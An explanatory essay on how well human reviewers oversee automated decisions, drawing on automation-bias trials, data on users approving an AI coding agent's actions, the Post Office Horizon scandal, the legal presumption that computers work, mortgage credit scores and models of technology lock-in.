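A reviewer has 480 minutes to decide 400 cases, and an independent check takes 12 minutes. Even if she does nothing else, she can check only 40 cases, or 10%, and must approve the other 360 unread. If she would disagree with the system in 5% of all cases and picks the 40 at random, she will find about 2 recommendations to override and approve about 18 others that she would have rejected had she checked them.

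Her override rate is 2 in 400, or 0.5%. This is the share of cases she checks multiplied by how often she disagrees with the system in those cases, so very different situations produce the same figure. A manager could misread it as showing that the system is right 99.5% of the time.

| Cases checked, out of 400 | Disagreement when checked | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5% | 2 |
| 40 | 5% | 2 |
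| 4 | 50% | 2 |

A manager who knows which 40 cases the reviewer checked can divide her 2 disagreements by 40 to get the correct disagreement rate, 5%. One day's figures are too few to rely on, because 2 disagreements in 40 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%. After twenty such days, the range narrows to roughly 3.5% to 7%. The estimate is reliable only if the reviewer picks cases at random. If she picks files that look suspicious, she will probably catch more errors, but her figures will exaggerate how often the system is wrong. A disagreement may also be her mistake rather than the system's.

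She could instead give every case 72 seconds. That is enough time to notice an award with an extra zero, but not to find out that the program used the wrong month's income. Checking every case properly would take ten reviewers.

### Automation bias

Reviewers sometimes defer to a system even when they have time to check its recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that contradicts it, leads people to act on bad advice and to overlook problems the system failed to flag. Psychologists first studied it in aviation, and much of the evidence now comes from studies of doctors.

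The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. However, the experimenters had invented the suggestions, and users would probably soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

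Training in the weaknesses of language models does not seem to be enough to protect doctors from bad recommendations. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. The recommendations had no errors for half the doctors and deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial measures the harm from bad advice, not whether doctors would do better without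 any advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

Physicians were misled mostly when a wrong answer seemed well supported. In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may have been more plausible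 anyway. Still, designers add sources so that people can check an answer, and here the physicians did look at the evidence and it often persuaded them to give up a correct answer.

Explanations can also fail to stop people from following a flawed AI system. *From model failure to system harm* summarises a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI system cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from following it.

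Other trials have found much less deference. In the trial behind *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read lung samples with and without AI help, and accuracy fell after AI help in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). One reason is that the system was rarely wrong. It displayed an incorrect prediction 120 times, and 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an erroneous prediction. If all 12 were among those 120, such harm occurred in about a tenth of the cases where the system was wrong, still far below the rate in the mammogram experiment.

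Doctors may also behave differently outside experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot's assessment wholesale, although comparing notes could miss a few serious errors.

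The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, concludes that how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. That conclusion fits these trials better than any single figure for how often people defer.

### Seconds per case

In 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, using a system that let them do so without opening the patient's file. ProPublica calculated from company documents that they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor formally made every decision, but nobody can assess a patient's medical need in 1.2 seconds, so the people who had chosen which diagnoses and treatments the system should match held the real authority.

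Cigna said it created the system to speed up payment of claims for certain routine screenings. It also said a denial should not cost patients extra if their doctor or hospital was in its network. Maya Miller, one of the reporters, told PBS that the system did approve some claims automatically, when the treatment matched a listed diagnosis, but that the story was about the claims it turned down. Automatic approval would speed up payment, but that doesn't explain why a doctor should sign a denial without reading it.

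Cigna also set short times for cases that a doctor did have to read. According to a later ProPublica article, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 allotted four minutes for a prior authorisation, a request for approval before an expensive treatment. Day, a doctor who reviewed such cases, recalled medical directors telling her that four minutes was not enough "if you want to do a good job."

Review times like these put an upper limit on how many of the decisions a doctor could have checked, which an override rate cannot do. They don't show how many decisions were wrong.

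The effect of haste on people who do look at a case is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. The AI's advice led them to overturn a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and to correct a mistaken one in 29 others. Time pressure barely changed the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The evidence on time pressure is only suggestive, because the researchers had too little data for formal tests. Difficulty may matter as much as time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. An agency that reserves its reviewers' time for simple cases may therefore let the system effectively decide the hard ones.

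### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents produce many small decisions for people to approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally needed the user's approval before each action, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Users could also let it act without approval and interrupt it if something looked wrong.

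In February 2026 Anthropic published data on how often people let Claude run without any manual approval. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reported. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a summary of the findings, reports that the share rose to more than 40% with experience. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong. Anthropic described a steady accumulation of trust, in text reprinted by The Greek Courier, but added that some users may just have been changing a default they never liked.

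Aghion and Tirole describe much the same arrangement in firms. A subordinate starts work without prior approval, and the boss can stop it later at some loss. She will overrule him only if she would lose more by letting him continue than by reversing what he has done. For a programmer, reversing an agent's work gets harder with every file the agent has changed, so the programmer may reasonably leave in place a mistake that would have been worth preventing.

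People can also approve each step without checking it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Like the benefits reviewer's 0.5%, that rate has several possible explanations, including that most of the commands were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

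Planting a known error in this way directly measures whether people check, which an override rate cannot do. But the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than a programmer who might delete a company's database. Anthropic also published the figures to support a new default in which software, not the user, screens each action, so it had an interest in human review looking weak. Even if the true detection rate were three times as high, reviewers would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

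Users were far more demanding about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. A plan is a higher-level decision than a command, and users can judge it independently because they know what they want from the work. They also see plans much less often. An organisation that wants people to keep real authority could probably achieve more by asking them to make a few well-chosen decisions than by asking them to respond to hundreds of prompts.

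### Blame for disagreeing

Critics of automated decisions often argue that reviewers defer to recommendations because an officer who wrongly overrides one is blamed for going against expert advice, while an officer who wrongly approves one can blame the system. Some procedures also make overriding more work. For example, the child-welfare department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, but not for following the recommendation.

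The extra paperwork is real, but the claim about blame rests more on plausibility than on measurement, and some cases contradict it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial-recognition match, the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer who had relied on it. The police chief blamed the investigation, not the technology.

People may instead fear the mistake that others are most likely to notice. A judge who follows a program's advice to release a defendant will face questions if that person commits a crime. If the judge overrides the advice and detains someone who would have done no harm, nobody can ever show that it was a mistake. Fear of blame would then discourage overrides in a benefits office that auditors watch closely, but encourage them in a bail court when the program recommends release.

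### People who overrule the system

American judges often override risk scores. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges frequently reject a recommendation to release a defendant and order detention instead. They have also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green calls most of these overrides detrimental, and the racial disparity is hard to defend, but they show that a recommendation need not become the decision. A judge has a case file, lawyers who argue both sides, and the authority to disagree with the score.

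Distrust can also lead people to reject good advice. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecast, even when the algorithm was more accurate. Algorithm aversion and its apparent opposite, automation bias, can both result from the difficulty of judging a system's quality. Someone who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones may accept too many or reject too many, depending on what they have seen of the system and what they fear.

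Staff with relevant information can catch a system's errors. In Allegheny County, a program scores reports of possible child neglect to help staff decide which families to investigate. Green cites an evaluation which found that staff overrode many of the program's mistaken scores. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who found no support in the citations also nearly always kept their own correct answer.

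Better design can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a green, amber or red rating of each recommendation from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings gave them a reason to look harder at particular cases. But the ratings also made the physicians dependent on three more automated systems, which would not flag an error that they all shared with ChatGPT.

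A simpler method is to ask people to record their own answer before they see the machine's. Green cites experiments in which this improved results. But reviewers must still judge every case fully and independently, so it saves little labour. The 400 cases in the example would still need ten reviewers.

### Does oversight legitimise bad systems?

Many laws and policies assume that a human reviewer will catch an automated system's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Green examined 41 such policies and proposals and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. He argues that the first approach allows a person to simply approve whatever the system recommends, that officials often use their discretion badly, and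 that none of the policies defined "meaningful" oversight.

He also claims that these requirements do harm. If people believe that a reviewer will correct a system's errors, they will accept a system they would otherwise reject. When it fails, its managers and suppliers can blame the reviewer, who chose neither the system nor the workload. In Detroit, his clearest example, the police chief had admitted that the facial-recognition system was wrong 96% of the time, yet he blamed a false arrest on sloppy investigative work. The Austrian employment service praised its job-seeker scoring program as objective and precise, but answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion".

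Green also criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which ruled in 2016 that judges could use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as the score informed the sentence and did not determine it. The court upheld the sentence before it, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The court's position is more coherent than Green suggests, since one factor among several can change the outcome of a few close cases without settling the rest. But a judge cannot reliably tell how much a score has influenced a decision, so the court had no good way of knowing whether the score had changed this sentence.

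The evidence supports a weaker version of Green's first argument. He wrote in 2021 that the vast majority of research showed that people could not reliably oversee algorithms. Later trials confirm that reviewers miss many errors, but they also show people catching a good share of them under favourable conditions, and Green himself treats possible improvement as an open question. A reviewer who catches 2 errors out of 20 has helped two claimants. She is a poor safeguard, but she is worse than no reviewer only if her presence leads the agency to adopt a bad system or leave one uncorrected.

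Green uses examples, but no comparison, to support the political claim that promising human review helps agencies keep programs they would otherwise drop. Nobody knows how many agencies would have given up their programs without that promise, and how many would have run them anyway. Officials in Detroit and Austria did use human review as a defence, so the effect seems real in some cases. Green proposes that an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it may use the system, which makes sense whichever group is larger. Review times, a random sample of full checks and a few planted errors would be enough to reveal most cases where reviewers approve recommendations without checking them.

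Green's argument also applies to the agency's ability to stop using the system. If a reviewer signs 400 cases each day but can fully check only 40, no one is available to decide the other 360 when the program is off. Yet her signature on every file makes the agency appear to have people who could take over the work.

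## How law and procedure come to assume the system

When a regulation, contract or court treats a system's output as the official answer, anyone who disagrees has to show that the output is wrong, often without being able to see how the system produced it. If an agency hired nine more people, a reviewer who now signs 400 files a day could start checking files properly right away, but changing the agency's rules would take longer.

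### Three stages of bureaucracy

Officials who deal directly with the public, such as benefits clerks, have traditionally had discretion to judge how a general rule applies to a particular person. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) described how computers had taken much of this discretion away from officials in large public agencies. Drawing mainly on the examples of Dutch student grants and traffic fines, they distinguished three stages in this change.

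In a street-level bureaucracy, officials judge cases and computers at most store the files. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials enter facts into a program that leads them through the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program gathers the facts and issues the decision, while the remaining staff maintain it, answer questions from the public and handle exceptions.

Suppose a student's grant depends on her parents' income, and her father lost his job in March. A street-level official who heard about this could decide that last year's income was a poor guide. A screen-level official fills in a form whose only box is for last year's income. At the system level, the program takes the figure from the tax office and sends out the award, and the staff learn about the lost job only if the student complains.

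In the last case, the analyst who chose last year's income when the agency built the program was still exercising discretion. Bovens and Zouridis therefore call system analysts and software designers the key actors in such an agency. An analyst may not think of such a choice as a legal one, but an analyst's questionable reading of the law affects every applicant, while a clerk's affects only the cases that clerk handles. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, calculated welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly across the fortnights.

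The three stages describe agencies that make huge numbers of similar decisions under detailed rules. They fit schools and police patrols badly, and an agency can stay at the screen level indefinitely. But they help explain why automated systems become harder to withdraw. If a street-level office loses its computers, its officials can still decide cases in their own way. A system-level agency may have no usable statement of its working rules outside the code, so someone would have to write those rules out before new officials could apply them.

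### How Horizon became official

A system can also acquire official status where people still make the final decisions. The British Post Office, a state-owned company, had its own auditors, investigators and lawyers. The people who decided whom to prosecute relied on Horizon, an accounting system from the computer firm Fujitsu that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed and often run a branch inside a shop, had to use it.

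Horizon became official in four steps, which overlapped in time:

1. Its output became the record of what a branch owed.
2. Contracts and procedures required people to use it.
3. Auditors checked people's compliance with its figures.
4. Courts presumed that it worked.

Horizon added up each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. A subpostmaster with paper accounts could check the entries for a mistake. With Horizon, subpostmasters could print their own transactions but could not see what the central system had done with them. In 2015 a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, received £8,000 in cash, and a fault allowed the delivery to be entered in Horizon four times. Horizon therefore counted £32,000, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

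The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. In practice, the Post Office demanded repayment of almost any shortfall unless the subpostmaster could explain it. At the end of each accounting period, subpostmasters had to declare that their cash matched Horizon's figure before they could continue trading. A software fault could make Horizon show a shortfall that did not exist. Some subpostmasters who could not find the missing money paid it themselves, and others declared cash they did not have, which is the crime of false accounting.

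Post Office auditors who visited a branch counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's figure. They used that figure as the standard for testing the subpostmaster, so even an accurate count could confirm a shortfall that did not exist. At Dalmellington, an auditor would have found £8,000 where Horizon showed £32,000.

### The presumption that computers work

English law once required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had worked properly at all relevant times, and that any faults had not affected the output. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, summarised this rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, in a debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

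The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended abolishing section 69 because it "serves no useful purpose", the Law Gazette reports, and the repeal took effect in 2000. The Commission had a point, because the section did little to uncover hidden software faults. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords let a store detective satisfy the requirement by saying that the tills were working.

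After the repeal, courts fell back on a presumption from the common law. They assume that a computer was working properly until somebody points to evidence that it was not, as the Ministry of Justice explains in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The presumption does not formally require defendants to prove their innocence, only to point to evidence that the software may have malfunctioned. Whoever relies on the output must then prove that the software was working, according to the *Call for evidence* from EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses.

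Horizon defendants usually failed to produce that initial evidence. The trade publication Computer Weekly reports the barrister Paul Marshall's explanation that the presumption left defendants to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when they could only point to the shortfalls. A jury would expect to see a shortfall after either a theft or a software fault. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records that might have shown which had occurred.

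The presumption also directs attention to the wrong probability. Suppose that in one year, among 10,000 branches, theft causes a large shortfall in 20 and a software fault creates a false one in 10. The software was correct for 99.9% of branches, so a witness could honestly call it reliable. Yet a third of the branches with a large shortfall have lost no money. A court trying one of those 30 subpostmasters needs to know how often a reported shortfall is false, which it cannot work out from the system's general reliability.

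Subpostmasters faced much the same problem in civil courts. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about shortfalls totalling about £26,000. When the Post Office sued him, he could not afford a lawyer, and the judge held that he had to show that the accounts he had signed were wrong. He lost in 2007 and went bankrupt after the court ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs. The ruling depended on the signed accounts, so abolishing the presumption about computers would not necessarily have saved him.

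### More than 900 convictions

Courts reportedly convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the eleven years before, according to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025). This rise from about 8 convictions a year to more than 50 should have been a warning that the software might be faulty, but people who already trusted Horizon could read it as proof that the system was exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden. Only an independent test of the software could have shown which explanation was right.

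It is hard to say how much of this was due to the presumption. A group of academics, PROBabLE Futures (2025), argued in evidence to the Ministry of Justice that the presumption undermines the presumption of innocence, and it did make these cases much easier to prosecute. But many defendants pleaded guilty, sometimes to false accounting in return for the Post Office dropping a charge of theft, so no court tested the evidence against them. The Post Office also failed to disclose what it knew about faults, though it had a duty to do so regardless of the presumption. And under the old rule, section 69, a Fujitsu employee might have testified that the system was working. That rule would have given defence lawyers a reason to ask questions, but it would probably not have prevented most of the convictions.

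Computer Weekly first reported the complaints of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and the courts took another decade to establish that they were right. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of taxpayers' money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the rest at once. Ministers accepted that the law might also clear some guilty people, because reviewing each case separately would have taken years.

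Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords in March 2026 that Capture, an accounting program that predated Horizon and ran from floppy disks, had also been faulty. The government has agreed to compensate Capture's victims, but the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal, according to Parallel Parliament.

### Still in the branches

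Horizon remains in use in October 2026, almost seven years after the High Court judgment. The version running in 2019 was better than the early ones, and the judge called it relatively robust, which gave the Post Office an argument for keeping it while looking for a replacement. But in a 2024 survey for the public inquiry into the scandal, most serving subpostmasters still reported unexplained discrepancies.

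The Post Office has repeatedly extended its July 1999 Horizon agreement with Fujitsu. In a 2021 notice, it set out an extension to March 2024 with an option for another year. Its *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* then moved the end date to March 2026. In a later notice, the Post Office moved the date to March 2027 and warned that the handover might need another 6 to 12 months, until March 2028 at the latest.

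The Post Office also tried to build a replacement itself, called New Branch IT, but gave up. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* describes the plan that followed, which was to spend £492 million on two contracts, £322.8 million for a company to provide services and £169.2 million for software. The Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Programme* reports that those contracts have now gone to Accenture and One View Commerce. Accenture will first take over running Horizon from Fujitsu, along with some of the people who know how it works, while the two firms build its successor.

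Horizon's operator will change first, and branches will keep using the system. The BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year* described a new system as "still a long way off" in November 2025. Ordinary switching costs explain part of the delay. When a new system replaces Horizon, software will still calculate what each branch owes. Subpostmasters most need the change to give them a way to see and dispute that calculation, and a new supplier doesn't guarantee one.

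### Reforming the presumption

The legal presumption has also survived. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, proposed removing it in April 2024, and the Labour peer who later became the responsible minister put her name to the amendment. Kidron tried again in December, when that peer was in government but the law had still not changed. In the debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2024), Kidron complained that the law had contained a "patently false" presumption for a quarter of a century. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence from January to April 2025.

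Ministers object that nearly all criminal cases now involve computer evidence, as Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* records. Requiring prosecutors to prove the reliability of every phone record and speed camera would slow down courts that already have long backlogs. This is a good argument against Chakrabarti's February 2026 proposal to bring back section 69.

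That objection is much weaker against the amendment she brought in March. Under that version, a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Courts would admit most phone records without argument and would properly examine a disputed branch account. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer, added that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function. He was relying on a short summary in a minister's letter, which doesn't show how thoroughly judges in those countries test software in practice.

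Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister preferred in March to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Kidron called this a "quick fix", and Arbuthnot pointed out that civil cases have separate rules, which would also need changing. New rules can give defendants a better chance to challenge computer evidence, but they would leave the presumption in place.

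Even that limited change has been slow to appear, and English courts still start from the position that the computer was right. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, amends fifteen parts of the rules, but none of the amendments deals with computer evidence. In September, the Ministry of Justice's web page still described its call for evidence as "closed", with no outcome. Lord Stockwood, another minister, has said work is under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

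### Mortgage credit scores

Credit scores from the company FICO became an official part of American mortgage lending largely through the purchasing rules of two companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two companies, which the federal government has controlled since 2008, buy home loans from lenders and turn them into securities for investors. A lender that wants to sell them a loan must follow their guides. In the mid-1990s they began urging lenders to use FICO scores, which predict from people's borrowing records how likely they are to repay. The guides later required particular FICO models, now known together as Classic FICO, for most loans.

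A lender normally obtains a score from each of the three national credit bureaus and uses the middle one, so a borrower with scores of 690, 705 and 720 is treated as a 705. That number goes into the loan's permanent data and helps to set the fee the lender pays, and investors use it to assess the risk. Reviewers check that the lender used the right score. A lender that disagrees with the model still has to supply the score to sell the loan, and this requirement works without any court having to presume that the model is accurate.

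Classic FICO dates from the mid-2000s or earlier, and FICO and its competitors have since produced newer models. Two of them, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, use changes in a borrower's balances over time and can count rent payments when a credit bureau has a record of them. In 2018 Congress told the federal regulator to set up a process for approving alternatives. The regulator approved both models in October 2022 and planned to make lenders supply scores from both from late 2025. It then dropped that timetable, and in July 2025 it announced that lenders could choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0, with FICO 10T to follow later.

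A new score took time to become usable after it was permitted. A 700 on one model means a different risk from a 700 on another, so fee tables, lenders' software and investors' forecasts need adjusting. Investors also want years of past loans rescored so they can compare the two scores. At the end of 2025, nearly all the loans the companies bought still came with Classic FICO scores.

Letting lenders choose between credit scores can also make borrowers look safer than they are. Suppose each of two scores is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low, independently of the other. Either score alone is right on average. But if a lender always submits the higher one, the score it submits will be 20 points too high in three cases out of four, and 10 points too high on average. Requiring all lenders to use the same model prevents this, even if the model is old.

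In November 2025, Fannie Mae stopped requiring a minimum credit score of 620 for loans assessed by its own underwriting software, which weighs many facts about the borrower and the loan. Some people excluded by the old cut-off may now get a mortgage. But the change replaced the cut-off with assessment by a larger automated system, and the credit score still affects the price of the loan.

### The case for standard systems

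Standard systems give the same answer to people in the same position, which officials often fail to do. In the early 1990s, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston examined mortgage applications from before credit scores were widespread in that market and found that lenders rejected Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than white applicants with similar finances. A score calculated without race can still disadvantage groups with worse or thinner records, but it prevents a loan officer from treating two identical records differently.

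Standardisation also makes results comparable. An investor can judge a pool of a thousand mortgages without meeting the borrowers, which makes more money available to lend. A researcher can look for a pattern of unfair refusals, which is difficult if every official uses different criteria. Correcting a fault in a shared program can also help everyone the fault affects.

*Digital discretion*, a review of research on computers in public services, suggests that automating officials' judgement can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. A program may treat an applicant more fairly but leave them with nobody to listen to an unusual problem. That trade-off is probably acceptable for parking fines, but in general it depends on how many cases are unusual and how much harm a wrong answer does.

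Consistency is a disadvantage when the standard answer is wrong. Suppose officials each wrongly refuse 5% of valid claims at random. Someone with a valid claim who applies twice, to different officials, has a 0.25% chance of being refused both times. If a fault makes a program refuse 5% of valid claims, the same claimants are refused however often they apply. They need to appeal to somebody who works from other evidence. Subpostmasters could appeal to a helpline, to auditors and eventually to a court, but for years all three started from Horizon's figures.

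## Why competition drives adoption and exit costs more than entry

American mortgage lenders used Classic FICO because the companies that bought their loans required it. Firms also adopt automated systems that nobody requires, and keep some after the benefit has gone. This is partly because a system can become more attractive as more firms choose it, and partly because leaving a system often costs more than adopting it did.

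### Adoption that feeds on itself

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models a market in which an option becomes more valuable as more people use it. IIASA, the research institute that issued the working paper, says the idea challenged economic orthodoxy so much that publication took six years and 14 rewrites. The journal version appeared in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

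Arthur counts any way of doing a job as a technology, so both software and clerks with paper files qualify. Suppose insurers enter a market one at a time, and each must choose between a claims program and a team of clerks. If nobody had chosen yet, half would prefer the program and half would prefer clerks. As more insurers choose the program, its supplier learns from them and improves it, and repair shops and hospitals adapt their own systems to it. Clerks also become a better choice as more insurers use them, because there are more training courses and more experienced people to hire.

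Take an insurer that prefers clerks. Before anyone has adopted either option, the program is worth *a* to this firm and clerks are worth *b*, with *b* larger than *a*. Each earlier adopter adds *s* to an option's value. If *m* firms use the program and *n* use clerks, the insurer picks the program when

*a* + *sm* > *b* + *sn*,

which rearranges to

*m* − *n* > (*b* − *a*) ÷ *s*.

The left side is the program's lead over clerks, and the right side is the strength of the firm's preference divided by the value of one more adopter. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this lead as a point of no return, because beyond it every newcomer makes the same choice regardless of its own preference.

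Puffert's *Path dependence* gives figures adapted from Arthur. Each firm values its preferred option at 10 and the other at 8, and each earlier adopter of an option adds 0.1 to its value. The critical lead, beyond which the number of adopters outweighs a firm's own preference, is therefore 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 firms. If 80 firms use the program and 59 use clerks, a firm that prefers clerks would get 15.9 from them and 16 from the program, so it chooses the program. Every later firm also chooses the program, so its lead keeps growing.

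Until one side reaches that lead, the outcome depends only on the order in which firms arrive. Each arrival moves the lead up or down by one, like a running tally of coin tosses, and on average it takes roughly 400 firms for one side to win. A small early advantage makes a large difference. If the supplier gives the program away to the first ten insurers, its chance of winning the whole market rises from 50% to about 75%.

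After that, a modest subsidy can't reverse the outcome. Suppose the program leads by 100 firms. An insurer that prefers clerks now gets 8 more from the program than from clerks (100 × 0.1, less its preference of 2), so a subsidy of 5 for hiring clerks would change nobody's choice. A subsidy of 10 would attract the firms that prefer clerks but not the others, and the market could still settle on either option. A subsidy of more than 12 would attract even newcomers that prefer the program, and could eventually drive out the program if it continued. Arthur concluded that a government trying to keep both options alive with subsidies is on a "razor-edge".

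One technology doesn't always take over a market. Arthur notes that two can coexist if the gains from wider use run out, or if users' circumstances differ enough. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s because one was more efficient and the other could handle more grades of cotton. Similarly, insurers might end up using programs for routine claims and clerks for unusual ones.

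### How often the worse option wins

The winner in this example need not be worse, since half the firms preferred it from the start. But Arthur also gave a case in which everyone ends up with the worse option. In Puffert's version, every firm values option A at 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and option B at 4 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter. The first firm chooses A because 10 is more than 4, and every later firm also chooses A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if those firms had all chosen it instead.

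Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that such errors last, because somebody can usually profit from preventing them. If B's supplier knew the figures, it could discount the first 20 sales, at a total cost of about 63 in these units. After that, B would match A without a discount and soon overtake it. Liebowitz and Margolis count an outcome as a market failure only if people had a feasible way to recognise and reach a better one. This excludes choices that look bad only in hindsight and those that would cost more to correct than the correction is worth.

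The most famous candidate is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it survived because typists had learned it and offices had bought machines to suit them. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis traced the claims of a dramatic advantage for the rival Dvorak keyboard to dubious experiments, and cited studies that put the advantage at 2 to 6% at most. Arthur suggested that petrol cars gained their decisive lead over steam cars between 1896 and 1898, when a few petrol models were temporarily better, and that steam might have served as well with equal development. His example is no easier to prove, because nobody built the steam cars that would test it.

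Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior options had no empirical support in private markets, but added that less was known about other settings. That qualification matters here because courts and welfare agencies make many automated decisions, and benefit claimants cannot switch to a rival supplier with a better way of assessing them.

Puffert replies that people often cannot foresee which option will turn out better, so nobody knows which one to subsidise. He also considers Britain's small coal wagons a strong example of an inefficient outcome. Liebowitz and Margolis are probably right that provable market errors are rare, but a system can become entrenched without anyone having made an avoidable error. They accept that sensible decisions based on imperfect information can have results that are "regrettable and costly to change".

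### Why a firm keeps a system that loses money

Arthur's model explains why the next firm adopts a system, but firms in the model choose once and never reconsider. Real firms can later abandon a system, at a cost.

Suppose adopting a system costs a firm £10m, and returning the work to people would cost £30m. The larger sum covers recruitment, rebuilding lost skills, recertifying the manual process and running both methods side by side for a while. The firm can earn 10% a year on its money. If it expects the system's yearly gain or loss, compared with manual work, to last indefinitely, then:

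- It adopts when the yearly gain exceeds 10% of £10m, which is £1m.
- It leaves when the yearly loss exceeds 10% of £30m, which is £3m.
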